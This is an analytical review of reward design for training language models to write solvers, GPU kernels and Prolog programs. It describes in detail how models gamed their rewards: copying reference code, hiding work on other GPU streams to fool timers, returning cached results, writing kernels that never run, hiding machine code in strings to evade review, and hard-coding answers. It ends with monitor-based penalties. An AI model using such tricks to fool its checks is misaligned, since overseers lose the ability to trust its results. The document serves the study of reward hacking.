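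They also tried mixing the rewards. Mixtures did best on problems of medium difficulty, reaching 16.2% on LiveCodeBench. After training on hard problems, some mixtures made the programs much longer without making them more accurate.

A reference solution can help without being part of the reward. Ouyang and colleagues also revealed parts of the solution to the model while it generated programs in training, then tested it without these hints. Revealing half the solution in complete syntactic units, such as whole statements, raised DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score from 14.9% to 16.2% with the test reward and from 15.5% to 16.5% with the Pylint reward. Hints address the exploration problem by making good programs more likely to appear in the group.

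The amount and form of the help still matter. With the Pylint reward, revealing three-quarters of the tokens at random cut the HumanEval score from 67.1% to 32.1%, while revealing the same share in syntactic units cut it only to 64.8%.

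## The knapsack experiment with and without structural checks

Massoudi and colleagues claim that the lazy-sort penalty was decisive, based on one comparison. Without structural checks, the pass rate fell from 97.8% to 74.8% and the gap rose from 5.0% to 34.7%. But the version without structural checks differed in much more than the penalty, and most of its failures don't look like lazy sorting.

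### The training runs

The policy started as Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open 14-billion-parameter coding model. Over 90 training steps, it wrote 64 programs for each of 360 SDS instances, or 23,040 in all, which took about four hours on 12 GPUs. GRPO often includes a penalty for diverging from the original model, but Massoudi and colleagues set it to zero.

Each version had three training runs, and each trained model wrote one program for each of the 1,000 test instances. The gap measures how far a selection falls short of the best valid score that any method in the comparison found, which isn't always the true optimum.

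| Method | Pass rate | Gap | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with structural checks | 97.8% ± 0.2 | 5.0% ± 1.3 | 0.19 s |
| Trained without structural checks | 74.8% ± 19.2 | 34.7% ± 14.1 | 0.12 s |
| Untrained model, best of 64 programs | 85.6% ± 1.3 | 28.7% ± 2.3 | 17.4 s |
| ShinkaEvolve | 91.6% ± 1.2 | 14.4% ± 2.0 | 0.13 s |
| Hand-written greedy rule | 98.3% ± 0.3 | 22.8% ± 1.3 | 0.001 s |
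| Hand-written local search | 98.3% ± 0.3 | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 0.17 s |
| CP-SAT | 98.3% ± 0.3 | 1.0% ± 0.0 | 1.2 s |

The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds. The times exclude how long a language model spends writing the program. ShinkaEvolve improves programs by repeatedly asking language models, here GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, to modify them. The local search starts from a random valid selection, adds or removes single items as long as the score rises, and then restarts from another selection.

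The trained policy did much better than 64 attempts by the model it started from, and its programs beat both hand-written heuristics. CP-SAT found better selections, but took about six times as long and used eight parallel workers. The policy's advantage over the greedy rule was largest where that rule did badly. On instances where the greedy rule fell at least 10% short, greedy heuristics had a median gap above 30%, while the trained policy's median gap was below 5%.

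A pass rate of 97.8% is probably close to the ceiling. The greedy rule, the local search and CP-SAT have the same average and spread, which suggests that they fail on the same instances, some of which may have no valid selection. The pass rate is harder to reconcile with the training logs. In the last third of training, 14% of groups contained no valid program among 64 attempts, yet the finished policy failed on only 2.2% of test instances with a single attempt. Massoudi and colleagues don't explain the difference.

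### What the trained model wrote

Across the three runs, 99.8% of the valid programs used simulated annealing. Massoudi and colleagues counted a program as annealing if its text contained a constraint check, the usual rule for sometimes accepting a worse selection, and plausible settings for the temperature and number of steps. All three runs started from a temperature of 1,000. One ran for 10,000 steps, another for 1,000, and the third until the temperature reached 1, which takes about 1,380 steps.

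The untrained model often wrote annealing programs too, but 29% of those compared each new selection with the best one so far instead of the current one. Suppose the best score so far is 14, the current selection scores 5, and a random swap would raise that to 6. A correct program always accepts this swap. The faulty program calculates a loss of 8 and, at a temperature of 2, accepts the swap with a probability of $e^{-8/2}$, or about 2%. Once such a program has moved away from a good selection, it rejects almost every swap.

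Another 30% of the untrained model's annealing programs didn't record the best selection found, and only 17% looked complete. These counts come from a coarse automatic reading of the text, and not every fault in the list is fatal. The one full solver that Massoudi and colleagues show from their trained policy doesn't record its best selection either. It prints its final selection under a comment that labels it the best found.

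Massoudi and colleagues argue that training repaired the algorithm rather than just making the model write a correct version more often. They searched all 191,699 distinct programs from the untrained model for one that worked well on every instance, and the best one they found still had a gap of 24.0%. But they first discarded any program that failed on even one of 30 screening instances, 60% of which they chose because the untrained model had done worst on them. A program that fails as rarely as the trained policy's would pass 30 random instances only about half the time, and its failures cluster on the hardest ones. So the search could have discarded programs as good as the trained policy's.

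After training, the policy had in effect learned to write one good program. Massoudi and colleagues took one solver from each run, chosen by a fixed rule, and ran it unchanged on all 1,000 test instances. These solvers passed 97.9% with a gap of 4.3%, slightly better than when the policy wrote a new program for each instance. Their hand-written annealing solver passed 95.6% with a gap of 5.3%. Most of the gain over the greedy rule therefore comes from using annealing correctly, which a programmer who knew the method could have done without training a model.

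### What the ablation removed

An ablation removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. In this ablation, Massoudi and colleagues replaced the entire execution term with a simpler one, which gives 1 for a valid selection, 0.5 for a selection that breaks constraints, 0.1 for output in the wrong form and 0 for a crash. The change removed the lazy-sort penalty and the keyword bonus, and altered the credit for respecting constraints. This table gives the total reward for a well-formatted program, excluding the solution score. The middle column also excludes the text rules.

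| Result of running the program | With structural checks | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or timeout | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Seven or more broken constraints | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| One broken constraint | 0.134 | 0.20 |
| Valid selection | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The simpler term adds 0.10 instead of 0.066 for going from one broken constraint to none, but it adds nothing for going from seven to one. If no program in a group is valid, the original reward is still higher for the ones that come closest, while the ablated reward is the same for all of them.

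Early in training, the keyword bonus may also have encouraged the policy to read the constraints. Removing either the bonus or the graded deductions could make a policy break more constraints, regardless of the lazy-sort penalty. The direction of the effect is uncertain, since Gao and colleagues got better programs when they left out partial credit.

The ablated runs weren't trained on outcomes alone either. The reward still included credit for format and for running, and the prompt still included a warning that greedy selection would probably get stuck. Reading that warning 360 times gave the model a lot of help in avoiding the shortcut. The experiment therefore compares two reward designs under a prompt that already discourages greedy rules, which is narrower than testing whether outcome-only training leads to them.

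### What went wrong without the checks

Massoudi and colleagues report that the model attempted simulated annealing in two of the three ablated runs, and that the most common failure was broken constraints. This doesn't match their statement that, without the penalty, the model "settles into a local optimum of greedy construction". If the policy had gone back to a competent greedy rule, it should have matched the hand-written one, but it had a lower pass rate and a larger gap.

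The three runs probably differed more than the published averages suggest. Massoudi and colleagues report that 74.8% of the ablated outputs were valid, 34.5% broke a constraint and 2.2% timed out, which adds up to 111.5%. The overlap they note between error categories can't explain the excess, because a valid selection can't also break a constraint. The 34.5% is more likely an average over only the two runs that broke any constraints. Averaged over all three runs, it becomes 23.0%, and the total is exactly 100%. The same correction fixes the figures for the minimal-prompt runs described below, which otherwise add up to 120%.

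On this reading, two runs each passed about 64% of instances, and the third passed about 97%, with no broken constraints. The third may be the run that never attempted annealing. If so, one of the three policies did fall back on a sound greedy rule, while the other two tried a more ambitious method and got it wrong. This is a guess, because Massoudi and colleagues don't report results for each run.

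They attribute the failed annealing programs to "passive filtering". When a random change breaks a constraint, the program discards it but lowers the temperature anyway, so a heavily constrained instance can use up the whole search on rejected changes. The better programs often keep trying until they find a valid change, and only then lower the temperature. This would explain poor scores but not invalid selections, because a program that starts from a valid selection and accepts only valid changes must end with a valid selection. The invalid outputs probably came from programs with an invalid starting point or an incomplete constraint check. The full solver printed from the trained policy also discards invalid changes instead of retrying, but it redraws its starting selection until every constraint holds.

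The 34.7% gap is ambiguous, like the other gaps in this experiment, because Massoudi and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a failed instance counts as a gap of 100%. If it does, failures account for 25.2 of the 34.7 points, and the valid selections had a gap of only about 12.7%, much better than the greedy rule's. If it doesn't, the valid selections had a gap of 34.7%, which is worse than greedy. The first reading fits two runs in which annealing partly worked, while the second would be closer to a policy stuck on crude heuristics.

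### How much three runs can establish

The difference between the two versions is probably real. The three runs without structural checks had a mean gap of 34.7% and a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points, so none of them can have had a gap below 18.4%. By the same arithmetic, no run with the checks had a gap above 6.5%. Every run with the checks therefore had a smaller gap than every run without them. If the checks made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 20.

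That result is reasonable evidence for the whole package but almost none for the lazy-sort penalty in particular. Massoudi and colleagues trained five other variants that kept the penalty and changed something else: the soft gate, the greedy bonus, the new normalisation, a diversity penalty and a minimal prompt. Their average pass rates ranged from 57.4% to 70.4%, so all five passed fewer instances than the version without structural checks. In the normalisation study, two runs collapsed and the third was fine, which is similar to the pattern the ablated runs seem to show.

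Policies therefore collapsed into violating the constraints with or without the penalty. The original recipe seems fragile, and almost any change to it can make a run fail. Researchers also tend to settle on a recipe because it works, so any later change looks harmful. Massoudi and colleagues don't say how many versions they tried first.

### A minimal prompt and a diversity penalty

The prompt ablation bears more directly on the lazy-sort penalty. The minimal prompt named the problem, the output format and the layout of the input, and dropped all the advice about search. The reward, including the penalty, was unchanged. The three runs passed 64.4% of instances on average, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, and their gap was 47.8%, the worst in the study. Massoudi and colleagues report that without the advice the model often defaults to greedy construction. The model still produced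 greedy programs despite the penalty, as one would expect, because the penalty doesn't apply to greedy programs that read the interactions.

This ablation has its own confound, because the minimal prompt also dropped some practical reminders, including a ban on outside solver libraries such as OR-Tools. With that prompt, 29.8% of outputs crashed, a figure that has no standard deviation and seems to come from a single run. If the model learned in that run to import a library that the harness didn't have, the crashes would have little to do with greedy heuristics, but Massoudi and colleagues don't report what the errors were.

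The full prompt was not sufficient either, since the untrained model had it for all 64 attempts and still fell 28.7% short. Massoudi and colleagues describe the prompt as a "contextual key" to behaviour that only training makes reliable, which seems to fit both results.

The diversity penalty cut the pass rate to 61.3% and raised the gap to 44.6%. Encouraging variety doesn't always do this much harm. In *Refining Hybrid Genetic Search for CVRP via Reinforcement Learning-Finetuned LLM*, Zhu et al. (2026) trained a model to write crossover operators, which combine two existing solutions into a new one, for a vehicle-routing solver. They stored operators during training to discourage copying, and the trained model's operators outperformed expert-designed ones. One reason may be that their model wrote a single component of an existing solver, while an SDS program has to handle every constraint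 itself, so an unusual program can be invalid in many more ways.

### Leaving a shortcut without a penalty

In at least one case, a model trained on scores alone moved away from programs that ignore how the parts of a problem fit together, which suggests that the penalty isn't necessary. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* describes training with no structural term in the reward on 12 problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, programming competitions that score the quality of a solution. In one problem, the program must group points and connect them efficiently. Before training, the model's best programs grouped the points by their position in the input list and largely ignored their locations. After GRPO training on raw scores, the programs grouped points that were close together.

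This comes from reading the code for one problem, and the models and tasks differ from those on SDS. The new programs were also still greedy. Models trained on raw scores wrote programs that picked the points nearest to a fixed starting point, while models trained on ranked scores wrote programs that repeatedly added the point nearest to the group so far. In SDS terms, training on the score alone moved the policy from something like a lazy sort to something like the greedy rule, but no further.

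The rewards on SDS would lead us to expect the same, since the solution score is already higher for the greedy rule than for a lazy sort. The difficult step is getting from the greedy rule to a working search.

### Job-shop scheduling

Massoudi and colleagues also applied the recipe to job-shop scheduling. Each job is a series of operations that must run in order, and each operation needs a particular machine for a fixed time. A machine can handle only one operation at once, and the aim is to finish the last operation as early as possible. Across 3,000 held-out instances, the trained policy passed 99.3% and averaged a 6.1% gap to the best known schedules. The gap was 10.5% in one run and 3.9% in the other two. In every run, the policy's programs beat local search and four simple rules, such as always starting the shortest waiting operation, and lost only to the OR-Tools solver.

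The job-shop result is useful evidence that the recipe can train a model to write good solvers for a second problem with quite different constraints, but it adds little to the argument about structural checks. Job-shop instances have no interaction values, so the lazy-sort rule can't be applied unchanged, and Massoudi and colleagues describe its replacement only as "light semantic shaping". They report no run without that shaping, so a recipe of prompt, hard gate and outcome score might have done just as well.

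The experiment may have been a response to reviewers. The research group IDEALLab lists one job-shop model as part of a "rebuttal package" in *Neural Solver Synthesis*, its public collection of 48 models, datasets and other files. IDEALLab also labels the project "ICML 2026", after a machine-learning conference, on the page for an SDS model, although the paper is still marked as a preprint. No other group appears to have published a replication.

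### The missing experiment

The obvious test is to delete only the penalty and keep the prompt, the keyword bonus, the graded deductions and the hard gate. A second version would delete only the bonus, because it is more likely than the penalty to affect constraints.

Three runs with the checks and three without wouldn't be enough. If pass rates vary between runs as much as they did in the ablation, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 16 points. With ten runs each it would fall to about 9, and the experiment could still miss a moderate effect but not a collapse. At 48 GPU-hours per run, those 20 runs would take 960 GPU-hours. Many university groups could afford that, and Massoudi and colleagues have released the code and the data.

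The experiment should also count the lazy sorts the policy writes at each step, because the final score doesn't show how the policy reached it. The text rule misses too many lazy sorts to be used for this count. A better method would be to change the interactions in an instance, rerun the program with the same random seed, and record whether the selection ever changes.

If the penalty is what removes lazy sorts, all kinds of them should become rare when it is applied but persist when it isn't. If it only moves the policy to another way of sorting, programs that call `sorted` should become rarer while the total number of lazy sorts stays about the same. If lazy sorts disappear within a few steps with or without the penalty, it had little effect. Part of this count needs no new training, because Massoudi and colleagues saved the raw programs when they reran the full recipe to measure how often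 groups contained a valid selection. Anyone with those logs could check how many lazy sorts there were to penalise.

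## Structural checks for GPU kernels and logic programs

Teams that train models to write GPU kernels have encountered many more shortcuts than the one Massoudi and colleagues penalised in one experiment, and they often explain which shortcut led them to add each check. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), usually in thousands of parallel threads. Programmers write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's low-level language for its GPUs, or in Triton, which looks like Python and handles some of the details automatically.

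In the usual task, the model receives a reference implementation, a correct program written with the PyTorch library, and must write a faster program with the same output. The harness compares the two programs' outputs on random inputs and times both. The speedup is the reference's running time divided by the new program's. Most of the studies below use KernelBench, a benchmark with 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete neural networks (Level 3).

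PyTorch contains fast, well-tested kernels for common operations. A program that only calls them is correct, has a speedup of about 1 and takes no effort to write, so it's hard for a model's first attempts at a real kernel to compete with it.

### Banning library calls

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained QwQ-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, to write CUDA kernels. An incorrect program scored zero and a correct one scored

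$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{program}}}.$$

Without further checks, a copy of the reference would score 1.3, while a real kernel that ran at half the reference's speed would score 0.8. Given eight successive tries at a test task, the untrained model produced a correct kernel only 11% of the time, and its average speedup was 0.08, counting failures as zero. Even its best try would therefore have scored only about 0.11 on average.

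GRPO makes the problem worse because a copy gets a very large advantage when every other program in its group fails. Baronio and colleagues think this is why a 7-billion-parameter model, which hardly ever wrote a correct kernel, often copied in their early experiments. They switched to the larger model partly for this reason. They also gave zero reward to any program whose text contained a sign of copying.

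| Shortcut | What the check bans |
|---|---|
| Calling PyTorch's version of the operation | PyTorch's neural-network functions |
| Trying a faulty kernel, then falling back on PyTorch when it fails | Exception handling |
| Inheriting everything from the reference program | The `pass` statement, which fills an empty class body |

Like the lazy-sort rule, these checks only inspect the program's text, but they remove the whole reward instead of deducting 0.04. They also penalise legitimate uses of exception handling and `pass`. This does little harm here, because a kernel seldom needs either and the policy can easily learn to avoid them.

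The published description of the library ban can't be complete. Baronio and colleagues write that they reject programs containing `torch.nn`, the part of PyTorch that holds its neural-network functions, but a finished kernel they show uses `torch.nn` to define its class and store its weights. Their prompt permits those uses, so the check presumably does too. PyTorch also offers some of the same operations under other names, such as `torch.conv2d`, so the ban blocks those operations only if it lists these names as well.

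On Level 2, even the larger model used a partial version of the shortcut. These tasks reward fusion, combining several operations into one kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. The model fused the simple operations and left the compute-heavy one, often a convolution, to PyTorch. In response, Baronio and colleagues banned all of PyTorch's functional operators.

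Calling PyTorch's convolution code was not obviously a shortcut. NVIDIA's engineers have spent years on that code, and a programmer who couldn't improve on it would sensibly keep it. The ban rules out a program that does so, even when it is the fastest one the model can write. But the ban also forces the policy to practise on the part of the task with the most to gain. In one example, the trained model wrote its own three-dimensional convolution, which ran 1.06 times as fast as the reference on the first attempt, 0.61 times on the third and 1.93 times on the seventh.

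### Timing loopholes

Copying is usually an exploration shortcut, because a faster kernel would score higher than the copy. A program that falsifies its measured runtime is a specification shortcut, because no legitimate kernel can match its apparent speed.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a timing loophole in KernelBench. A GPU can run several queues of instructions, called streams, at once, but the benchmark's timer measured only the main stream. The policy learned to write programs that ran their work on another stream, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. Of 250 programs, 82 used this loophole, and the apparent overall speedup was 18-fold.

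Li and colleagues report that changing the prompt was not enough, so they made the timer wait for every stream. This repairs the outcome reward rather than adding a structural check. A program can still use extra streams, but hiding work there no longer raises its reward, however the code is written. Their final results show an average speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. Their account of the repair doesn't include a new count of exploits.

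They describe three other ways of faking speed:

- The program returned an object that did the computation only when the harness checked the answer, after the timer had stopped.
- It shrank the problem, for example by reducing the number of inputs it processed.
- It stored an earlier result and returned it whenever new data arrived at the same memory address. Some of these stale results were close enough to pass the correctness test.

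The harness now accepts only an ordinary PyTorch tensor that already occupies memory, which blocks delayed computation. When a reward jumps, a second model also inspects the code and compares it with the three most similar known exploits.

Li and colleagues also limit each reward to 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. They justify the number by saying that a 1.5-fold speedup is already good, but the limit is measured in standard deviations, not speedups. The limit slows the policy's move towards an exploit but doesn't reverse it, because an undetected exploit still gets the highest reward in its group.

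In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) counted exploits on 235 newer kernel problems. They ran existing AI agents without training them further, so their figures show what models do before they are trained with rewards on the task. The checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at lower numerical precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
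| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work on another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a stored result | 67 | 1.6% |

These are only the exploits that the checks caught. Lower precision is a borderline case, because Lin and colleagues allow it on some problems if the results stay accurate enough.

Several of Lin and colleagues' defences correct how run time is measured. For example, the harness moves the input data to a new memory address before each timed run, so programs can't use the address to look up a stored result. Other defences are outright bans, such as the one on extra streams, which Lin and colleagues accept also excludes some legitimate optimisations.

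Some submissions got around checks on the source code by storing precompiled machine code as text and loading it when the program ran. A person or model reading the source would have seen only a long string of characters.

Lin and colleagues have another defence that needs no list of tricks. For each problem they calculate the shortest time the hardware could possibly take:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right).$$

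In one of their examples, the estimated minimum is 0.06 milliseconds. If a program appeared to finish in 0.03 milliseconds, either it would have fooled the timer or the estimate would be wrong, so they treat any such result as a reason to investigate. The estimate can be wrong because it uses only the sizes of the arrays. A program could legitimately beat it by skipping unnecessary work when most of the values are zero, for example. The test also misses any exploit that makes a slow program look plausibly fast.

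### Kernels that do nothing useful

If a rule requires a custom kernel, a model may include one only to satisfy the rule. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes six kinds of shortcut that GPT-5 took while being trained to write Triton. In five of them, the program includes a custom kernel.

Their first defence is a reachability check. It parses the program into a syntax tree, finds every kernel, and follows function and class names from the program's entry point. If it can't reach any kernel, the reward is zero.

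| Shortcut | Reachability check |
|---|---|
| The program only calls the library | flags |
| It defines a kernel but never calls it | flags |
| It calls the kernel only on a branch that never runs | misses |
| It runs the kernel and discards the result | misses |
| It passes the library's result through a kernel that copies it | misses |
| It uses kernels that add zero or multiply by one | misses |

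The check therefore catches two of the six kinds. Tehrani and colleagues leave the rest to a second GPT-5, which reads each program that passes. Its instructions list the known shortcuts and include a category for unknown ones.

These checks matter because any program that seems to work earns a substantial reward, even if it is slow. The reward is a logistic function of the speedup over PyTorch's compiler, so a correct program gets 0.43 at half the compiler's speed, 0.55 at the same speed and 0.77 at twice the speed. After training, 77.0% of the model's first attempts were correct, up from 43.7%, but the share that beat the compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. Tehrani and colleagues say one reason for this smaller gain is that the reward increases only mildly with speed.

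### Checking that the kernel runs

A rule that checks only a program's text may do little to prevent shortcuts. When training AutoTriton, an earlier model for writing Triton, its developers gave zero reward to any program without the marker that identifies a Triton kernel. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the released model in *DR. KERNEL* and found shortcuts in about 10% of its Level 1 programs, including kernels that carried the marker but never ran.

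Liu and colleagues check what happens during execution instead. Their harness records every Triton kernel that the GPU launches. It runs each program in both training mode and normal use, because PyTorch programs can behave differently in the two, and one program had skipped the real computation in training mode. The harness marks a program as incorrect if no kernel runs "in either mode", but this wording leaves unclear whether a kernel has to run in both modes or only one.

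This method catches kernels on branches that never run, which the reachability check misses. It doesn't catch kernels that copy their input or multiply it by one, because those kernels run.

Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the check, and applied the check when evaluating both versions. The share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as the reference stopped improving after about 50 steps in the version trained without the check, but kept rising and finished much higher in the version trained with it. This is good evidence that the check helped the model learn to write real kernels.

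Liu and colleagues also tracked how often a 14-billion-parameter model used shortcuts while it was trained with the check on. On Level 2, the rate fell from about 20% to 3%. On Level 1, the finished model used a shortcut in 1.7% of cases, compared with 10% for AutoTriton. The count seems to come from the same check that determined the reward, so it would miss any shortcut the check can't detect. They don't plot the rate for a run without the check, so some of the fall could have happened anyway as the model got better at writing kernels.

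### Lazy optimisation

Once the policy had to run a real kernel, it often wrote one for a trivial part of the task. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimisation. In their example, the program uses its own kernel for a simple sum and leaves everything else to PyTorch. The kernel is real and the output is correct, but the kernel accounts for 0.014% of the program's GPU time.

During training, the share of programs at least as fast as the reference rose steadily, while the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training, caused by small differences between the software that generates programs and the software that updates the model. Correcting for these differences made training smoother but barely raised the share of programs that were at least 1.2 times as fast.

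They then changed the reward to pay for the share of running time that the policy's own kernels cover. A correct program earns

$$R = 1 + \text{speedup} + \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}},$$

where $T_{\text{generated}}$ is the GPU time spent in the generated kernels and $T_{\text{total}}$ is the GPU time for the whole program. The speedup counts only up to 3, and an incorrect program earns nothing.

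Suppose the reference takes 10 milliseconds, of which 8 go on a convolution and 2 on simple operations. Here are four correct programs:

| Program | Total time | Speedup | Share covered | Reward without share | Reward with share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom kernel for one trivial step | 10 ms | 1.00 | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Simple operations fused into a 0.5 ms kernel | 8.5 ms | 1.18 | 6% | 2.18 | 2.24 |
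| Good custom kernels for everything | 8 ms | 1.25 | 100% | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Slow custom kernels for everything | 20 ms | 0.50 | 100% | 1.50 | 2.50 |

The new term increases the best program's lead over the lazy one from 0.25 to 1.25. Unlike GRPO, Liu and colleagues' training method doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, so a larger lead pushes the model more strongly towards the better program.

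The term also ranks the slow rewrite above the fused version, even though it takes more than twice as long. Custom kernels for everything would earn a higher reward than the fused version even if they took 42 milliseconds, over four times as long as the reference. Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term dominates because the share can't exceed 1, and that this prevents the policy from covering more of the task with inefficient code. But most speedups in this field are also close to 1, so the two terms have similar weight.

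Their argument does hold for a program that only wastes time. If the work left to the library takes less time than the whole reference, slowing down a custom kernel always loses more in speedup than it gains in share. The problem arises only when a program replaces good library code with something worse. Even then, the term may help with exploration, because a policy can't learn to speed up a convolution that it never writes.

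Liu and colleagues also filter the training data by the same share. They remove every program below 30%, keep half of those at 35%, and keep all of those at 40% or more. This filter would discard the fused version in the example, even though it is the best program a model could produce if it can't write a fast convolution.

### Results with the share reward

In Liu and colleagues' ablation, adding the share reward and the filter substantially raised the share of programs that reached a speedup of 1.2, and made training more stable. A version of the filter with a sharp cut-off at 30% did worse than the gradual one but better than leaving out both the share reward and the filter. They present these comparisons as training curves. For the finished models, they give these figures for Level 2:

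| Model | Speedup of at least 1 | Speedup of at least 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 30.6% | 9.2% |
| 8-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 46.0% | 20.0% |
| 14-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning | 49.2% | 25.6% |

The trained models wrote many more kernels with a worthwhile speedup, but lazy optimisation probably didn't disappear. Programs with a speedup between 1 and 1.2 made up 3.2% of the smaller model's output before reinforcement learning and 26% afterwards. Some of these may be real optimisations on tasks with little room for improvement, so the figures don't give an exact rate of lazy optimisation.

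Only 1.9% of the larger model's Level 2 programs reached a speedup of 1.2 over PyTorch's compiler, which already fuses simple operations. A stronger baseline removes most of the benefit of a trivial kernel without any structural check. Liu and colleagues used the compiler only for evaluation, so they didn't test whether it would work as well in the training reward.

*daVinci-kernel* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward and filter, and adds a library of optimisation techniques that the model builds during training. A text rule rejects any proposed technique that suggests falling back on PyTorch. Before a technique enters the library, the model must also use it to achieve a speedup of at least 1.2× on the original task.

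The ablations test the library while keeping the share reward in place. Without the library, 51.6% of the 8-billion-parameter model's Level 2 programs at least matched the reference's speed, but only 16.5% reached a speedup of 1.2. With the library, the figures were 44.8% and 22.1%. The share reward alone therefore left many small speedups, and adding the library shifted the balance towards larger ones.

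Small differences between these papers' results mean little. When Fu and colleagues reran Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, 9.4% of its Level 2 programs reached 1.2, compared with the published 20.0%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, they found 18.1% instead of 25.6%, although more of its programs at least matched the reference than in the published results.

### Logic programs that state the answer

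A similar shortcut appears in Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules, and an engine works out what follows from them. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO to solve school arithmetic problems by writing Prolog. They wanted programs that a person could audit, with the numbers in the problem as facts and the calculation as rules.

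The model could instead solve the problem in ordinary text and write a program that only stated the result. In one example, it took seven steps to work through a question about baking cakes, then wrote a program containing only the statement that the answer is 10. The program runs and gives the right number, so it gets full credit for correctness.

Mellgren and colleagues compared three suites of rewards. Suite 1 rewards correct answers, Prolog syntax and the right format. Suite 2 adds similarity to a reference program. Suite 3 adds a structure reward, and changes the weights during training so that correctness counts for more towards the end.

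The structure reward gives 0.25 for each helper predicate (a named fact or rule other than the main one), up to 0.75, and 0.30 for each arithmetic constraint, up to 0.90. If the main rule directly assigns a number as the answer, the total falls to a fifth of its value. A program with no helpers and one constraint that just states the answer therefore gets 0.06 instead of 0.30.

A program could easily evade this by storing the answer in a helper fact, looking it up in the main rule and adding one trivial constraint. Under the published rules it would get 0.55, about nine times as much, without calculating anything.

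In their main results, the closest measure to a rate of hard-coding is structural validity, the share of programs with at least one helper and one constraint. A program without helpers can still do a real calculation, so low validity doesn't always mean hard-coding. This table gives accuracy followed by structural validity on 375 problems, for four prompts. The model had up to 20 attempts at each problem and stopped as soon as a program returned any number.

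| Prompt | Suite 1 | Suite 2 | Suite 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal template | 85.3% / 0.3% | 84.5% / 0.3% | 82.9% / 0.0% |
| Structured steps | 89.9% / 1.6% | 84.5% / 3.2% | 83.7% / 89.6% |
| Structured steps, then self-review | 88.5% / 1.3% | 88.3% / 0.3% | 87.7% / 91.5% |
| Every number as a named fact | 66.9% / 94.7% | 73.6% / 92.5% | 62.4% / 90.4% |

With two of the prompts, Suite 3 raised structural validity from under 2% to about 90%. It had no such effect with the minimal template, perhaps because that prompt includes a program that just sets the result to "final numeric answer", so a model that writes such a program is following instructions rather than taking a shortcut. With the remaining prompt, the programs already had the required structure under Suite 1.

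Mellgren and colleagues conclude that accuracy trades off against auditability, and they interpret this as a form of reward hacking. The table supports a weaker claim. With the self-review prompt, structural validity rose by 90 percentage points and accuracy fell by less than one. The large accuracy losses came with the prompt that requires a named fact for every number, which did badly under all three suites. Accuracy also fell more when the model had only one attempt. With the structured prompt, it fell from 85.3% under Suite 1 to 64.3% under Suite 3. Retries closed much of that gap, so many of the extra failures were probably programs that returned no number.

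The weights may explain some of the lost accuracy. A wrong number still earns half the credit for correctness. Late in training, when correctness has a weight of 0.45 and structure 0.25, a wrong number lowers the reward about as much as losing nearly all the credit for structure. Structure matters more early in training, when both weights are 0.15.

The rise in validity doesn't prove that the programs do the reasoning, because the measure counts the same features that the structure reward is based on. The program with the answer hidden in a helper fact would count as valid. Suite 3 also changed several things at once, so the results can't show how much the hard-coding penalty contributed.

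### Evidence of displacement

In sequence, the kernel studies look like a clear case of displacement. After developers banned library calls, models wrote kernels that never ran. When a check required the kernel to run, models wrote kernels for trivial steps. AutoTriton is the best example. Its reward required a marker in the text, and the finished model sometimes included the marker without using the kernel. The machine code hidden in strings is another example, because its main advantage over ordinary code is that a reviewer can't read it.

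However, researchers may not have described the shortcuts in the order that models adopted them. In July 2025, Baronio and colleagues reported models that rewrote only the simple operations, seven months before Liu and colleagues named lazy optimisation. The agents that Lin and colleagues tested produced many kinds of exploit without any training on the problems. Models may therefore be able to use the whole range from the start. Blocking the most common kind would then make the next one easier to notice, even if it had not become more frequent. The studies also used different models, tasks and definitions of a shortcut, so their rates can't be read as a trend.

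The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement is the fall from 20% to 3% during Liu and colleagues' training. That figure covers only one kind of shortcut, so it can't show whether displacement occurred without a count of the others. Someone could test for displacement by sorting the programs from their two 8-billion-parameter runs, with and without the execution check, by kind. Displacement would appear as a larger share of trivial kernels in the run with the check. If the share was the same in both, the check would have removed one shortcut without encouraging the other.

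## Training against a shortcut detector

In their kernel experiments, Liu and colleagues apparently counted shortcuts with the same check that set the reward. Two later studies measured cheating independently of the penalty. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had another language model label the programs, and found that a penalty from a good detector almost eliminated cheating. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each program against the real tests, and found that most policies trained against a fairly accurate detector still learned to cheat.

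According to Wong and colleagues, Baker and colleagues (2025) warned early on that penalising a model for signs of cheating in its written reasoning can leave the cheating in place and make the reasoning less revealing.

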